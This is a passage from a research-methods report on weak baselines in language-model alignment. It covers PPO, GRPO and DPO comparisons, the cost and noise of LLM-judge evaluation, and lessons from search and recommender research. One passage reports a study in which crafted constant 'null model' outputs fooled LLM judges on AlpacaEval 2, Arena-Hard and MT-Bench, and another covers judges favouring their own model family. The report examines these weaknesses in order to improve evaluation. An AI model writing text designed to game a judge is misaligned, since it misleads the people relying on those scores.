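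PPO did best on every task, except that iterative DPO gave a slightly higher share of safe answers, though its answers were less helpful. Direct comparisons gave weaker evidence for PPO, since the difference could well be due to chance. On 100 dialogue prompts, GPT-4 preferred PPO's answer 42 times and DPO's 30 times, with 28 ties.

In the study, plain PPO solved only 18.0% of introductory programming problems, less than half of what the model solved before PPO training. Normalizing the advantages raised this to 38.1%, larger batches to 42.3%, and slowly updating the reference model to 44.4%. A researcher who had paid only for the plain run could have reported in good faith that PPO makes the model much worse. On dialogue, the same three changes raised the score only from 0.706 to 0.718, so the damage from a poor set-up depends heavily on the task.

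Xu and colleagues also gave a theoretical reason why DPO might do worse. Suppose there are three possible answers, A, B and C, and the only preference pair ranks A above B. DPO's loss reaches its minimum once B has probability zero, even if the model gives a 90% probability to C, which appears nowhere in the data. PPO discourages this by penalizing the model for writing answers that are unlikely under the reference model.

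But the comparison gave PPO an advantage. DPO ran with β = 0.1 and one learning rate, and only its batch size was tuned. In a side experiment on dialogue, DPO scored about the same for β between 0.05 and 0.2. That range did not include the 0.01 that Ivison and colleagues settled on, or the values between 0.003 and 0.01 that Gorbatovski and colleagues later found best in three of their four set-ups. In contest programming, the DPO model wrote meaningless code. This may reflect a real weakness of DPO on that kind of data, but a badly chosen setting can also cause it.

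Ivison and colleagues ran a more even test. They started from the 13-billion-parameter version of Tülu 2, an openly available model, and trained it with DPO and with PPO on the same five preference datasets. In pilot experiments, they tried three values of β and three learning rates for DPO, and four penalty strengths and several batch sizes for PPO. They then scored the resulting models on 11 benchmarks.

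PPO had the higher average on all five datasets, by 0.1 to 1.2 points. The mean lead of 0.7 points was statistically significant, but differences on some individual skills were larger and went in both directions. PPO was 2.9 points better at coding and 2.3 points better on safety, but 2.5 points worse on truthfulness. The choice of data mattered much more. With DPO alone, the average ranged from 51.5 to 61.0 across 14 datasets.

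On AlpacaEval 2, PPO's mean lead over DPO was 3.4 points, close to the 3.8 points that Meng and colleagues reported for SimPO over DPO with Llama-3-8B. Leaving PPO out of a comparison can therefore omit a baseline whose lead over DPO is nearly as large as the reported gain. The models and data differ, so this doesn't show that PPO would have matched SimPO.

### Newer sweeps of PPO, GRPO and DPO

In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026), Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues at Apple published results for every setting they tried. On a safety task, they trained the 7-billion-parameter model Zephyr and measured how much its average reward rose while the model stayed within a fixed distance of its starting point. They calculated that no method could raise the average reward by more than 2.764 within that distance.

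| Method | Settings tried | Worst gain | Median gain | Best gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 13 | 1.886 | 2.066 | 2.117 |
| PPO | 13 | 0.918 | 1.698 | 2.084 |
| DPO | 18 | 0.512 | 1.361 | 1.690 |

At their best settings, GRPO and PPO were nearly equal and both well ahead of DPO. But the best DPO run beat 6 of the 13 PPO runs. A paper that compared a tuned DPO model with one PPO run at an arbitrary setting would have had almost an even chance of finding DPO better. Even the worst GRPO run beat the best DPO run, so on this task a single GRPO run would have been a safer baseline.

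The experiment may understate DPO's performance for two reasons. PPO and GRPO train directly on the reward that the researchers measured, while DPO learns only from preference pairs. DPO's best result also came at the lowest β and the lowest learning rate in its grid, so lower values might have done better.

The ranking was different when the same researchers trained a 1-billion-parameter model to write summaries. GRPO's best gain was 0.282, DPO's was 0.218, and PPO's was 0.187, not counting two slightly higher PPO runs that they excluded as too noisy. They also retrained PPO and GRPO with five seeds and measured the reward gained over the whole range of distances from the starting model, not just the best gain. By that measure, PPO beat GRPO on both tasks with every seed.

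Li's results agree with those from the safety task, but only on GSM8K, the benchmark that matched the training data. At 1.5 billion parameters, GRPO scored 58.0% on GSM8K and DPO scored 49.1%. On MATH, which has harder problems, they scored 26.6% and 26.5%. Li did not tune either method.

Together, these studies suggest that a well-run PPO or GRPO baseline is often stronger than DPO, though not on every task. A paper without such a baseline can still show that its method beats DPO, but not that it beats the best known method. Adding a single low-compute PPO run doesn't solve the problem, because PPO's results depend heavily on its setup.

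### How much compute academics have

In April 2024, Khandelwal and colleagues surveyed 50 academic AI researchers from 35 institutions, most of them PhD students, about the hardware they could use for a project. A typical respondent could use four GPUs for days, and some could for weeks. About 85% had no budget for cloud computing. Two thirds rated their satisfaction with their institution's hardware at 3 out of 5 or lower, and some complained about long waits, especially before deadlines. The team recruited respondents through Twitter, Slack channels and word of mouth, which may have attracted people who were unhappy with their hardware.

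Most of these researchers are limited by GPU time rather than money. A typical allocation covers nine default runs, which take about three and a half days on four A100s, but not the 81 days needed to try 24 settings for each of the nine methods. A single PPO run takes nine times as long as a DPO run, or more than three days.

A group that knows how to speed up training can run more baselines on the same hardware. Khandelwal and colleagues tested combinations of standard techniques for faster training and found that the best combination was on average 4.3 times as fast as an unoptimized set-up. With four A100s, the time to pre-train a 1-billion-parameter model fell from 41 days to 18.

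Larger studies have measured how access to compute affects who does AI research. Ahmed and Wahed (2020), in *The De-democratization of AI*, analyzed 171,394 papers from 57 computer science conferences. They found that large technology companies and elite universities had increased their presence at major AI conferences since 2012, and attributed the growing gap between these institutions and non-elite universities to differences in access to computing power. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (2024) found that purely academic teams had become less common in compute-intensive research topics, and warned that influential models would get less outside scrutiny as a result. Neither finding is about how well researchers run their baselines.

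### Do small budgets cause weak baselines?

Part of the link between budgets and weak baselines is well documented. Fair comparisons are expensive, many academics have little compute, and some researchers say they cut experiments for this reason. Li left out reinforcement learning on larger models and used default settings, citing hardware and the number of runs. Ivison and colleagues cut their larger datasets to about 60,000 examples to save compute. Khandelwal and colleagues write that research groups often avoid controlled pre-training experiments because of the cost, but they don't report how many do.

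Li and Ivison and colleagues were comparing existing methods and had no new alignment method of their own to defend. Their statements show that limited compute shrinks experiments, but it is only an inference that it also leads inventors of new methods to neglect the baselines. Showing that would require the number of runs for each method and the cost per run across a sample of papers, and papers seldom report the number of runs.

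A small budget also doesn't explain why the new method gets most of it. A researcher with money for 25 runs can give 24 to the new method and 1 to DPO, or 13 to one and 12 to the other, at the same cost. In the earlier example, where the methods are equally good, the first split produces a spurious gain of 3.9 points on average and the second produces almost none.

Cost can still contribute to the uneven split in tuning. Inventing a method takes many runs, and by the time it works, the researcher has tuned it as a by-product. Tuning the baselines is a separate expense that improves only the results the new method has to beat. Both the budget and the incentive to publish discourage it, because the extra runs take weeks of GPU time and will most likely shrink the gain the researcher can report. This explanation is plausible, but none of the studies above tests it.

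Some cases fit other explanations better. Xu and colleagues had enough compute to train a 34-billion-parameter model with PPO for 16 passes through the programming data. DPO takes much less compute, but they left its β and learning rate fixed in their main experiments. They were studying PPO, so they tuned that instead. Unfamiliarity with a rival method may explain the untuned IPO baseline in the *GAW-PO* experiments. Confirmation bias may explain why Hong and colleagues took DPO's failure on Llama-2 as support for ORPO, since people look harder for mistakes when a result surprises them.

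If training costs were the main cause of weak baselines, such baselines should be rare in fields where training is cheap. Recommender systems are a useful test because many of their models cost far less to train than an 8-billion-parameter language model. Berling and colleagues could run full grid searches for six recommenders, yet few of the recommender papers that Shehzad and Jannach checked fully documented their tuning. This indirect evidence suggests that cheaper compute alone would not make baselines strong.

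## What LLM judging costs, and how much a cheap evaluation can detect

Researchers must score every model they train while tuning a method, and the usual benchmarks use a paid LLM judge for this. The fee is small for one model but becomes a noticeable part of the budget when a study compares many methods at many settings. Most ways of reducing the fee make the scores noisier or less trustworthy.

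### The price of a judged comparison

Providers charge for language models by the token (a word or piece of a word), with one price for text the model reads and a higher price for text it writes. Judging one model therefore costs

cost = prompts × (input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price)

On AlpacaEval 2, the judge reads the instruction and two answers and writes only a one-token verdict. According to its documentation, a run over all 805 prompts costs less than $10, or about 1.2 cents per comparison. Arena-Hard costs about 2 cents per judgment, partly because the judge writes its own solution before comparing the answers.

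Suppose a study compares eight methods and trains each with 24 settings. Judging all 192 models on AlpacaEval 2 takes 154,560 comparisons and costs up to $1,920. Arena-Hard adds 192,000 judgments and $3,840. At $72 per training run, the estimate used above, training the models costs about $13,800, so judging makes up almost 30% of the total.

Newer judges can be much cheaper. The costs in the table below are calculated for a judge that reads 1,200 tokens per comparison and writes 300 tokens per Arena-Hard judgment. For GPT-4 Turbo, these token counts give costs close to those stated for the benchmarks. The prices for GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-6 Astra come from OpenAI's *Pricing* page as of September 2026, and those for GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna come from a later OpenAI price list.

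| Judge | Price per million tokens (input / output) | AlpacaEval 2, one model | Arena-Hard, one model | Both benchmarks, 192 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | $10 / $30 | $9.70 | $21.00 | $5,890 |
| GPT-4o | $2.50 / $10 | $2.40 | $6.00 | $1,620 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $10 / $50 | $9.70 | $27.00 | $7,050 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $2 / $10 | $1.90 | $5.40 | $1,410 |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 / $0.50 | $0.10 | $0.27 | $70 |

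Researchers pay less if they can wait for results. OpenAI's *Flagship models* price list shows a 30% discount on eligible background requests to several models, including GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Luna, if the requests are allowed to take two hours, and a 40% discount if they are allowed eight.

Costs rise quickly when the judge has to write or read more. If GPT-6 Astra wrote 2,000 tokens of reasoning before each AlpacaEval verdict, judging one model would cost about $90. Judging all 192 would cost about $17,300, more than training them. Tests of AI agents can produce long records of actions for the judge to read. At 50,000 tokens per task, judging 805 tasks would cost about $80 per model, even with GPT-6 Sol.

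Some methods also need a judge during training. Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, studied a method in which GPT-4o grades candidate answers against a rubric of six criteria. One training run took about 126,000 calls, half to write example answers and half to grade candidates. To save calls, they sent all six candidates for a prompt in one call, though GPT-4o sometimes returned too few scores. If each grading call used 3,000 input tokens, the grading would cost roughly $480 at current GPT-4o prices, and repeating it for 24 settings would cost about $11,500.

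That makes such methods expensive to tune as baselines. Tsai and colleagues ran two related methods, SPPO and online DPO, but searched only two learning rates. Both performed worse than the starting model, and the researchers sensibly drew no conclusions about either.

### Ways to spend less on judging

The simplest way to save money is to judge only the final model for each method. Judging eight models on AlpacaEval 2 costs less than $80, compared with up to $1,920 for all 192. Researchers then need another way to choose among each method's 24 settings, such as the loss on held-out preference pairs, which takes almost no compute. But this loss measures how well a model distinguishes between answers that other models wrote, so the setting with the lowest loss may not produce the best answers. If researchers use the judge to tune their own method and the loss to tune the baselines, the new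 method has an advantage even if every method gets the same number of settings.

A reward model is a better substitute because it scores the answers that the trained model writes. It also runs on the researchers' own GPUs, so there is no fee. Ahrabian and colleagues scored all their settings with a reward model. But if the same reward model labeled the preference pairs or provided the reward for PPO, it will tend to give higher scores to models that have learned its mistakes.

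Researchers can also use a cheaper judge. AlpacaEval's documentation compares judges with people on about 650 pairs of answers, each rated by four people. The last column covers pairs in which one answer was clearly longer.

| Judge | Price per 1,000 comparisons | Agreement with the human majority | Chose the longer answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | $13.60 | 69.2% | 68% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | $5.50 | 68.1% | 65% |
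| Llama 3 70B | $0.40 | 67.5% | 79% |
| One person | $300 | 65.7% | 64% |
| Always picking the longer answer | $0 | 62.2% | 100% |

Llama 3 70B agreed with people here almost as often as GPT-4 did, at 3% of the price, but it did much worse as a judge on the harder prompts of Arena-Hard. Li and colleagues used four judges to rank 20 models and compared each ranking with the one from human votes on Chatbot Arena. Their agreement measure gives a pair of models 1 point if both rankings confidently put them in the same order, −1 if they confidently disagree, and 0 if either ranking doesn't confidently order them. The average was 90.9% for GPT-4 Turbo and 65.6% for Llama 3 70B. A model's general ability doesn't reliably predict how well it judges either, since Claude 3 Opus, then Anthropic's top model, reached only 66.7%.

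Researchers can also save money by quoting the baselines' win rates from an earlier study. The comparison is fair only if the same version of the judge scored both sides, which is becoming impossible for older results. AlpacaEval 2's default judge, a preview version of GPT-4 Turbo, shut down on March 26, 2026, as a user pointed out in the OpenAI forum thread *Deprecation notice*. A judge can also change without the researcher noticing. According to Make's *OpenAI model deprecations on March 26, 2026*, the automation platform Make now sends requests for this model to GPT-4.1, although its menu may still show the old name. An October 2026 thread on the OpenAI Developer Forum gives January 14, 2027 as the shutdown date for GPT-4.1 itself and for GPT-4o.

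Researchers who saved the baselines' answers can have a new judge score them for a few dollars, without retraining. If researchers saved only the old win rate, they can't separate the effect of the new method from the effect of the new judge.

Finally, researchers can use fewer prompts. The fee falls in proportion, but the results become less precise.

### The standard error of a win rate

Suppose the judge prefers the tested model's answer on a random prompt with probability p. Each verdict is then 1 or 0, with variance p(1 − p). The average of n independent verdicts has variance p(1 − p)/n, so the standard error of the win rate is

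SE = √( p(1 − p) / n )

With p = 0.25 and n = 805, the standard error is about 1.5 percentage points. AlpacaEval's documentation lists the same error for a model with a win rate of 26.5%. The error is somewhat smaller on AlpacaEval 2, where the judge gives probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts. Gorbatovski and colleagues report a standard error of 1.18 points for a DPO model with an uncorrected win rate of 20.0%, while the formula gives 1.41.

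Comparing two models adds their errors together. If the evaluations are independent and both models score around 25%, the standard error of the difference is √2 × 1.53, or 2.16 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5% significance level, the true difference must be about 2.8 standard errors, or 6 points. (The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, the threshold for significance, and 0.84, the margin needed to clear that threshold 80% of the time.)

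| Prompts | Standard error of one win rate | Detectable difference, independent evaluations | Detectable difference, paired (ρ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.3 | 17.1 | 12.1 |
| 200 | 3.1 | 12.1 | 8.6 |
| 500 | 1.9 | 7.7 | 5.4 |
| 805 | 1.5 | 6.0 | 4.3 |
| 2,000 | 1.0 | 3.8 | 2.7 |
| 10,000 | 0.4 | 1.7 | 1.2 |

All figures are in percentage points and assume win rates near 25%. Halving the error takes four times as many prompts, so it costs four times as much.

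Many reported gains are smaller than 6 points. SimPO's lead over DPO on Llama-3-8B, for example, was 3.8 points on AlpacaEval 2. With the errors above, a true difference of that size would be significant in only about 42% of comparisons between two independent evaluations. An observed difference would have to exceed 4.2 points to be significant, so every significant result would overstate the true gain. If researchers publish only significant results, small evaluations will therefore exaggerate published gains.

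### Pairing by prompt

Researchers can detect smaller differences at no extra cost by comparing the two models prompt by prompt. Some prompts are easy to win because the reference answer is poor, and others are hard for almost any model. Subtracting one model's verdict from the other's on the same prompt removes this shared variation. If ρ is the correlation between the two models' verdicts, the standard error of the difference becomes

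SE of the difference = SE × √( 2(1 − ρ) )

A correlation of 0.5 lowers the detectable difference on 805 prompts from 6.0 to 4.3 points. Two models trained from the same SFT model on the same preference pairs often give similar answers, so the correlation may well be higher.

Suppose DPO wins on 201 of the 805 prompts and a new method wins on 233, a difference of 4.0 points. If we treat the two results as independent, the standard error of the difference is 2.2 points, and the difference is not significant. But if both methods win on 130 of the same prompts, the new method wins alone on 103 and DPO wins alone on 71. The methods' results differ on only these 174 prompts, so the standard error is about √174/805, or 1.6 points, and the 4.0-point difference is significant.

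AlpacaEval's software saves the verdict for every prompt, so a paired analysis needs no new judging. But it requires verdicts for both the method and the baseline, and researchers who copy a baseline score from a results table don't have the baseline's verdicts. Tsai and colleagues judged all their models on the same prompts but did no paired analysis.

### What the error bars leave out

AlpacaEval reports an error for its length-controlled win rate, but Tsai and colleagues point out that this error measures how precisely the length regression fits, not how much the win rate would change with different prompts. In their experiments, it was never more than 0.26 points, while the error of the uncorrected win rate reached 1.9. Gorbatovski and colleagues report errors as small as 0.06 points for length-controlled win rates on Mistral 7B. If that were the uncertainty from the choice of prompts,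 a difference of 0.2 points would be significant. Researchers can get a more realistic error by repeatedly drawing a random sample of the prompts and recalculating the length-controlled win rate.

Even a correctly calculated standard error over prompts applies only to the particular models trained, and leaves out how much the results would change with another training seed. Tsai and colleagues trained each configuration once and say that they don't know the variation between runs. If results vary between seeds with a standard deviation of s points, and each method has one run, the variance of the difference grows by 2s². With s = 1, the detectable difference for the paired comparison rises from 4.3 to 5.8 points, and with s = 2 it rises to 9.0. Adding prompts doesn't reduce this part of the error. A standard deviation of 2 points is plausible, since two of Li's DPO runs that differed only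 in the seed were 4.1 points apart.

Noisy judging also adds to the apparent gain from trying many settings. If researchers choose among 24 equally good settings on the same 805 prompts used for the final score, the winner will score about 2 points above the average through luck with the prompts alone (again assuming ρ = 0.5).

### What judges reward besides quality

More prompts and seeds make a win rate more precise, but they don't correct a judge's consistent bias toward something other than quality. The best-known bias is toward length. People also favor longer answers to some extent, as the table of judges shows, so a judge with this bias doesn't always depart from human preferences. But model developers can exploit a fixed judge far more systematically than they can exploit a changing group of people. When Dubois and colleagues introduced length control, open models trained with human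 feedback dropped furthest in the ranking, as would be expected if their developers had benefited from the judge's bias toward length.

Length control reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it. In *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024), a Llama-3-8B model's length-controlled win rate ranged from 23% to 29% depending only on the length it was told to aim for. Some of this variation may reflect real differences in quality, since a very short answer can leave out something useful. Still, the 6-point range is wider than many reported gains.

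Formatting and detail also affect LLM judges' scores. Li and colleagues told Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct to answer in more detail, and its Arena-Hard score rose from 44.5% to 53.5% without any training. That 9-point increase is larger than SimPO's 7.5-point lead over DPO on the same benchmark, also measured without a length correction. When Li and colleagues added style control, which corrects for headers, bold text and lists as well as length, the request for more detail lowered the score slightly, from 41.7% to 39.8%.

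Judges may also favor models that resemble them. Li and colleagues found that GPT-4 Turbo ranked OpenAI's models slightly higher, and Anthropic's models lower, than human voters did. Combining its verdicts with those of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro reduced this bias and raised agreement with the human ranking to 91.5%.

The resemblance can come from the training data. Tsai and colleagues cite research on "preference leakage", a judge's tendency to favor models trained on data from the judge itself or a related model. The leakage score averaged about 24% when the judge had produced the training data itself, and about 3–9% when another model from the same family had produced it.

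Their own experiment had this problem, as they acknowledge. GPT-4o wrote example answers for training, graded the candidates, judged the final models and was one of the opponents. Training raised the length-controlled win rate of Llama 3.1 8B by 13.6 points when GPT-4o graded the candidates and by 8.4 points when Llama 3.1 70B did. GPT-4o may be a better grader, or it may have favored a model trained on its own grades. The experiment can't separate the two explanations because GPT-4o was the judge both times.

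*Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (Zheng, Pang and colleagues, 2024) tested "null models", which return the same text whatever the prompt. One crafted text achieved a length-controlled win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 57.5% for the best verified model on the leaderboard. Length control raised the null model's win rate from 76.9% to 86.5% because the text was short. The same approach scored 83.0% on Arena-Hard and 9.55 out of 10 on MT-Bench, an older judged benchmark.

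The null models show that a very high win rate is possible without a single useful answer. They don't show that ordinary alignment papers have inflated scores. Simple persuasive messages won less than 1% of comparisons, so the high scores required deliberate manipulation, which anyone reading the answers would have noticed.

Style control and combined judges address ordinary biases but offer no obvious protection against text designed to fool a judge. Among later studies, Gorbatovski and colleagues also compared methods on math problems whose answers can be checked without a judge. Tsai and colleagues cite the null-model result as a reason to treat high length-controlled win rates, including their own best of 70.2%, as evidence of what GPT-4o prefers rather than of general quality.

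### How bias can favor the new method

A bias that affected every model equally would do little harm to a comparison. It becomes a problem when researchers use the judge to tune one method more than another. Suppose the judge's score for a setting is

score = Q + B

where Q is the quality of the answers and B is the part of the score that comes from bias, such as a preference for long answers. Researchers who pick the highest-scoring of 24 settings are selecting for high B as well as high Q. A baseline with one default setting gets whatever B that setting happens to produce. Even if all 24 settings have the same Q, the new method will come out ahead.

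A gain that comes from the judge's preferences is harder to detect than one that comes from a lucky run, because those preferences stay the same and the gain persists across new seeds and prompts. Using human raters or a judge with different biases might reveal it.

The same selection can happen before the formal search begins. If researchers use the same judge to check versions of a loss that they later discard, the judge's preferences can influence the method's design. Tuning the baselines as much as the method would then remove only part of the method's advantage.

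Training data can have a similar effect. The ratings in UltraFeedback come from GPT-4, which is in the same model family as AlpacaEval 2's default judge. Every model trained on these ratings learns some of GPT-4's preferences, but a model whose training method fits the ratings more closely may learn more of them. Its higher win rate could then partly reflect a closer match to those preferences.

We don't know how much of any published gain comes from this. To measure it, researchers would have to judge the same models again with people or an unrelated LLM, and check whether the new method's lead shrinks by more than chance would explain.

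### Judges compared with human raters

The main argument for LLM judges is that human judges cost far more. AlpacaEval's developers paid $300 per 1,000 human comparisons. At that rate, judging 192 models on 805 prompts would cost about $46,000, compared with less than $2,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. People also took about ten hours per 1,000 comparisons, while GPT-4 took 24 minutes. Without LLM judges, most researchers would probably test fewer baselines and settings, which would make the comparisons worse in another way.

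Human raters are also an imperfect standard. GPT-4 agreed with the majority of raters more often than a single rater did, partly because raters disagree with one another so much. Errors in individual verdicts also tend to cancel out over hundreds of prompts, which helps explain how a judge that matches the human majority on only about two thirds of pairs can still rank models well. AlpacaEval's length-controlled ranking correlated at 0.98 with Chatbot Arena's. With style control applied to both Arena-Hard and Chatbot Arena, their agreement was 98.6% on Li and colleagues' measure.

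These results are strong evidence that judges can tell good models from bad ones, but weaker evidence that they can distinguish two versions of the same model, one trained with DPO and the other with SimPO. The 0.98 correlation comes from 38 models of very different quality, and a ranking can correlate well with human votes and still be too imprecise to separate models of similar quality. MT-Bench's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, for example, was 89.9%, but it scored 26.6% on the stricter agreement measure, mainly because it could rarely separate two models with confidence.

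Tsai and colleagues note that the 0.98 correlation was established with AlpacaEval's default judge and reference answers, so it may not hold for GPT-4o or any other replacement judge. Human judgments are still affordable for a final check. At $300 per 1,000 comparisons, comparing the new method's best model directly with the best baseline on all 805 prompts would cost about $240.

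## Baseline numbers copied from earlier papers

The easiest way to get a baseline score is to copy it from an earlier paper, which takes no training or judging. This does no harm if the earlier researchers set the baseline up well, but otherwise everyone who copies the score repeats their mistake.

Suppose a well-tuned DPO model would have a win rate of 20% on some benchmark, but the first paper to report a DPO score gives 14%. Five later papers copy the 14% and introduce methods that score 15%, 16%, 17%, 18% and 19%. All five methods are worse than well-tuned DPO, but the series looks like steady progress because every paper reports a gain over DPO and every method beats the one before it.

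Fresh runs would probably have exposed the error. If five groups each ran DPO themselves, and each had an independent 50% chance of setting it up badly, the chance that all five got it wrong would be about 3%, compared with 50% if they all copied one score. Copying also makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because five papers that agree on DPO's score may all depend on one training run.

### A decade of search research

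The best-known study of weak baselines comes from information retrieval, the field that studies search engines. *Improvements that don't add up* (Armstrong, Moffat and colleagues, 2009) checked whether a decade of reported gains had produced better systems for ad hoc retrieval, in which a system ranks a fixed set of documents for new queries. The check was possible because of TREC, an annual evaluation in which research teams run their systems on the same documents and queries. The organizers keep the scores, so anyone can compare a later result with the best original one.

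The survey covered two major conferences, SIGIR from 1998 to 2008 and CIKM from 2004 to 2008. *Relative Significance is Insufficient*, a companion workshop paper by Armstrong, Zobel and colleagues, counts 87 SIGIR papers and 21 CIKM papers with scores on TREC's ad hoc, web, terabyte and robust collections. The main measure was mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when relevant documents rank nearer the top.

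Many of the papers reported statistically significant gains, but the scores showed no upward trend over the decade. Baselines often scored below the median system from the original TREC evaluation. Only three papers reported an ad hoc result better than the best automatic system from that evaluation, even though later researchers had the benefit of hindsight.

The gains didn't add up because each paper measured its gain from its own baseline. A researcher could start well below the best known system, improve significantly, and still only match results from years before. A paper's final score depended more on how high its baseline was than on when the paper appeared. Better baselines were freely available. Terrier, a public search system, scored 0.248 on the TREC 7 collection, which beat all but four of the results published after Terrier's release in 2005. The papers were also hard to compare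 because the 108 papers used 83 different test collections, which researchers had built from 11 original ones.

Unlike in the DPO example, most of the search researchers reported only results from their own experiments. Copying the best earlier score would have shown how weak their baselines were.

Armstrong and colleagues accept the objection that the best of many TREC submissions owes part of its score to luck, like the best of many tuning runs, but they still find it surprising that ten years of improvements so rarely beat that submission. Armstrong, Moffat and Webber also ran an experiment that doesn't depend on which baselines researchers chose. They tested five public search systems on nine TREC collections from 1994 to 2005 and used the results as a reference for comparing submissions from different years. Neither the median nor the top submissions had improved overall.

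The survey doesn't show that search research stood still, although people often cite it as if it did. In *Examining Additivity and Weak Baselines*, Kharazmi, Scholer and colleagues (2016) point out that the survey's charts mix short queries with long ones, and that the record score usually came from long queries. Weak baselines were still common, but when Kharazmi and colleagues compared short-query results only with the short-query record, they found that later researchers had beaten it more than once, and that on two collections most published results had.

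### Additivity

A weak baseline would do little harm if a technique that adds three points to a weak system also added three points to a strong one. Researchers call this additivity. It can fail when two techniques fix the same problem. For example, a filter that removes mislabeled preference pairs may help plain DPO a lot but do little for a version that already tolerates wrong labels.

Armstrong and colleagues tested whether the gains from standard techniques add up by switching the techniques on and off in one search engine. The gains did add up on average, but the effect of each technique depended on which others were on.

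Kharazmi and colleagues ran a broader test with newer techniques. They took 71 systems that teams had submitted to TREC's web track and applied nine versions of diversification, which reorders search results so that the top ones cover different meanings of a query. They split the systems by original score into 19 weak, 42 medium and 10 strong baselines. The table shows how many baselines became significantly better or worse. Each row covers three versions, so the entries are ranges.

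| Source of the query's subtopics | Weak baselines improved | Strong baselines improved | Strong baselines harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| TREC's own list | 89–95% | 0–30% | 0% |
| A web directory | 21–26% | 0% | 0–80% |
| None used | 0–42% | 0% | 20–40% |

Even with TREC's own list, which a real search engine wouldn't have, the techniques improved nearly all the weak baselines but at most three of the ten strong ones. Without the list, they never significantly improved a strong baseline and often made it worse.

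The strong systems still had room to improve. Kharazmi and colleagues used the official relevance judgments to put each system's results in the best possible order. These ideal rankings scored 24% higher on average than the diversified ones, for strong systems as well as weak ones. They also looked at published data on a different technique, which other researchers had applied to 30 systems for searching short social media posts. That technique, too, improved most of the weaker systems but none of the strongest.

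Testing a technique on many weak baselines helped only a little. Techniques that improved most of the weak systems were less likely to harm the strong ones, but did not necessarily improve them. The evidence for this pattern is limited to nine techniques and ten strong systems. Still, testing without strong baselines was common. Kharazmi and colleagues examined seven SIGIR papers on diversification from 2010 to 2012 and found that none of the baselines fell in the range they classed as strong.

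These experiments tested search engines, so we can't infer from them how often additivity fails in alignment. But they show why a gain over a badly tuned DPO model is weak evidence even for the modest claim that the new idea helps. An idea that raises a DPO model from 14% to 18% may do nothing for one that tuning has already raised to 20%.

### The MovieLens 10M baselines

In research on recommender systems, low baseline scores stood in results tables for years before anyone corrected them. Rendle, Zhang and Koren (2019), in *On the Difficulty of Evaluating Baselines*, studied MovieLens 10M, a dataset of about ten million film ratings. Researchers hide a random 10% of the ratings and predict them from the rest. The score is the root mean squared error,

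RMSE = √( average of (predicted rating − actual rating)² )

so lower is better. Over five years, papers at leading conferences had reported steadily lower errors with new methods, all of them well ahead of older baselines such as matrix factorization.

Matrix factorization describes each user and each film by a list of numbers and predicts a rating from how well the two lists match. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), one of several ways to find the numbers, adjusts them step by step until it has one good set, while the Bayesian version averages the predictions of many plausible sets. Rendle and colleagues reran both methods.

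| Method | Error in earlier papers | Error when rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix factorization, SGD | 0.8256 and 0.803 | 0.7720 |
| Matrix factorization, Bayesian | 0.8197 | 0.7633 |
| MRMA, the best new method (2017) | 0.7634 | not rerun |

The difference between 0.7633 and 0.7634 is too small to matter. The important change is that the Bayesian method's error fell by 0.0564 when experts set it up, which cancels the whole of MRMA's apparent lead. Some extensions of matrix factorization from about 2009 did better still. A model that also used the dates of the ratings and the list of films each user had rated reached 0.7523, and a further addition brought it to 0.7485. (These models knew which films a user had rated in the hidden data, though not the ratings. Without this information they did slightly worse.)

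The old baseline scores came from papers that introduced new methods. At least two such papers reported 0.8197 for the Bayesian version. Separate runs are unlikely to agree to four decimals, so one paper probably copied the figure from the other.

Careful readers could have noticed that something was wrong with the table. The baselines RSVD and Biased MF are essentially the same method, yet their errors are listed as 0.8256 and 0.803. That difference of 0.0226 is larger than the 0.0181 separating LLORMA, a new method in 2013, from MRMA in 2017. The Bayesian version had also been the best way to train matrix factorization on a similar dataset from Netflix, yet here it was among the worst methods.

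A small search was enough to fix the baselines. For the SGD version, Rendle and colleagues tried only eight settings, combining four values of a penalty on large numbers with two learning rates, all from ranges that had worked on the Netflix data. They ran this search with lists of 64 numbers and then used the best setting for lists of up to 512. The Bayesian version has no learning rate to tune, and its results improved with longer lists and more computation. Many papers with weak baselines try more than eight settings, so knowing where to search mattered more here than the number of tries.

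The experiment shows that five years of published comparisons had ranked the methods in the wrong order. It doesn't prove that matrix factorization is better than MRMA, because Rendle and colleagues didn't retune the new methods, and they acknowledge that these might improve too. This time the old methods were the ones run by experts, since Rendle and Koren had developed several of them.

### The Netflix Prize

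Rendle and colleagues contrast MovieLens 10M with the Netflix Prize, a public competition to cut the error of Netflix's own recommender, which was 0.9514, by 10%. The winning team reached an error of 0.8554 after about three years.

Many participants used plain matrix factorization and kept finding better ways to run it. The errors they reported for it on the public leaderboard's test data fell from 0.9094 to 0.8985. That improvement of 0.0109 is larger than the leaders' progress in a year of the competition, when they went from 0.8712 to 0.8616 by combining many models. The earliest results, on a slightly harder test set, had errors as high as 0.94.

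Researchers had different incentives on the two benchmarks. The competition ranked entries by error, however old the method, so participants had good reason to improve matrix factorization. Academic publishing rewards novelty, and a researcher who gets a better score from a well-known method has little to publish. Researchers therefore had little career incentive to correct a weak baseline result on MovieLens 10M, and it could stand for years.

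The methods that worked best in the Netflix competition were still the best on MovieLens 10M a decade later. Rendle and colleagues therefore recommend shared benchmarks where people have an incentive to improve old methods.

### What a significance test or grid search leaves open

The MovieLens papers followed many of the usual rules for good experiments. Rendle and colleagues argue that three of these rules are necessary but not enough to show that a baseline was run well.

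The first is to report statistical significance. A significance test measures how much results vary within one set-up, so a badly set-up baseline can give nearly the same bad score every time. One of the MovieLens papers reported a standard deviation of 0.0004 for the Bayesian baseline's error, and the correction of 0.0564 was about 140 times as large.

Sharing code and settings doesn't solve the problem either. Researchers who rerun the same code will reproduce any mistake in the set-up along with the score. The wrong baseline scores on MovieLens 10M persisted even though the dataset was public, the test procedure was simple, and plenty of code for the baselines existed.

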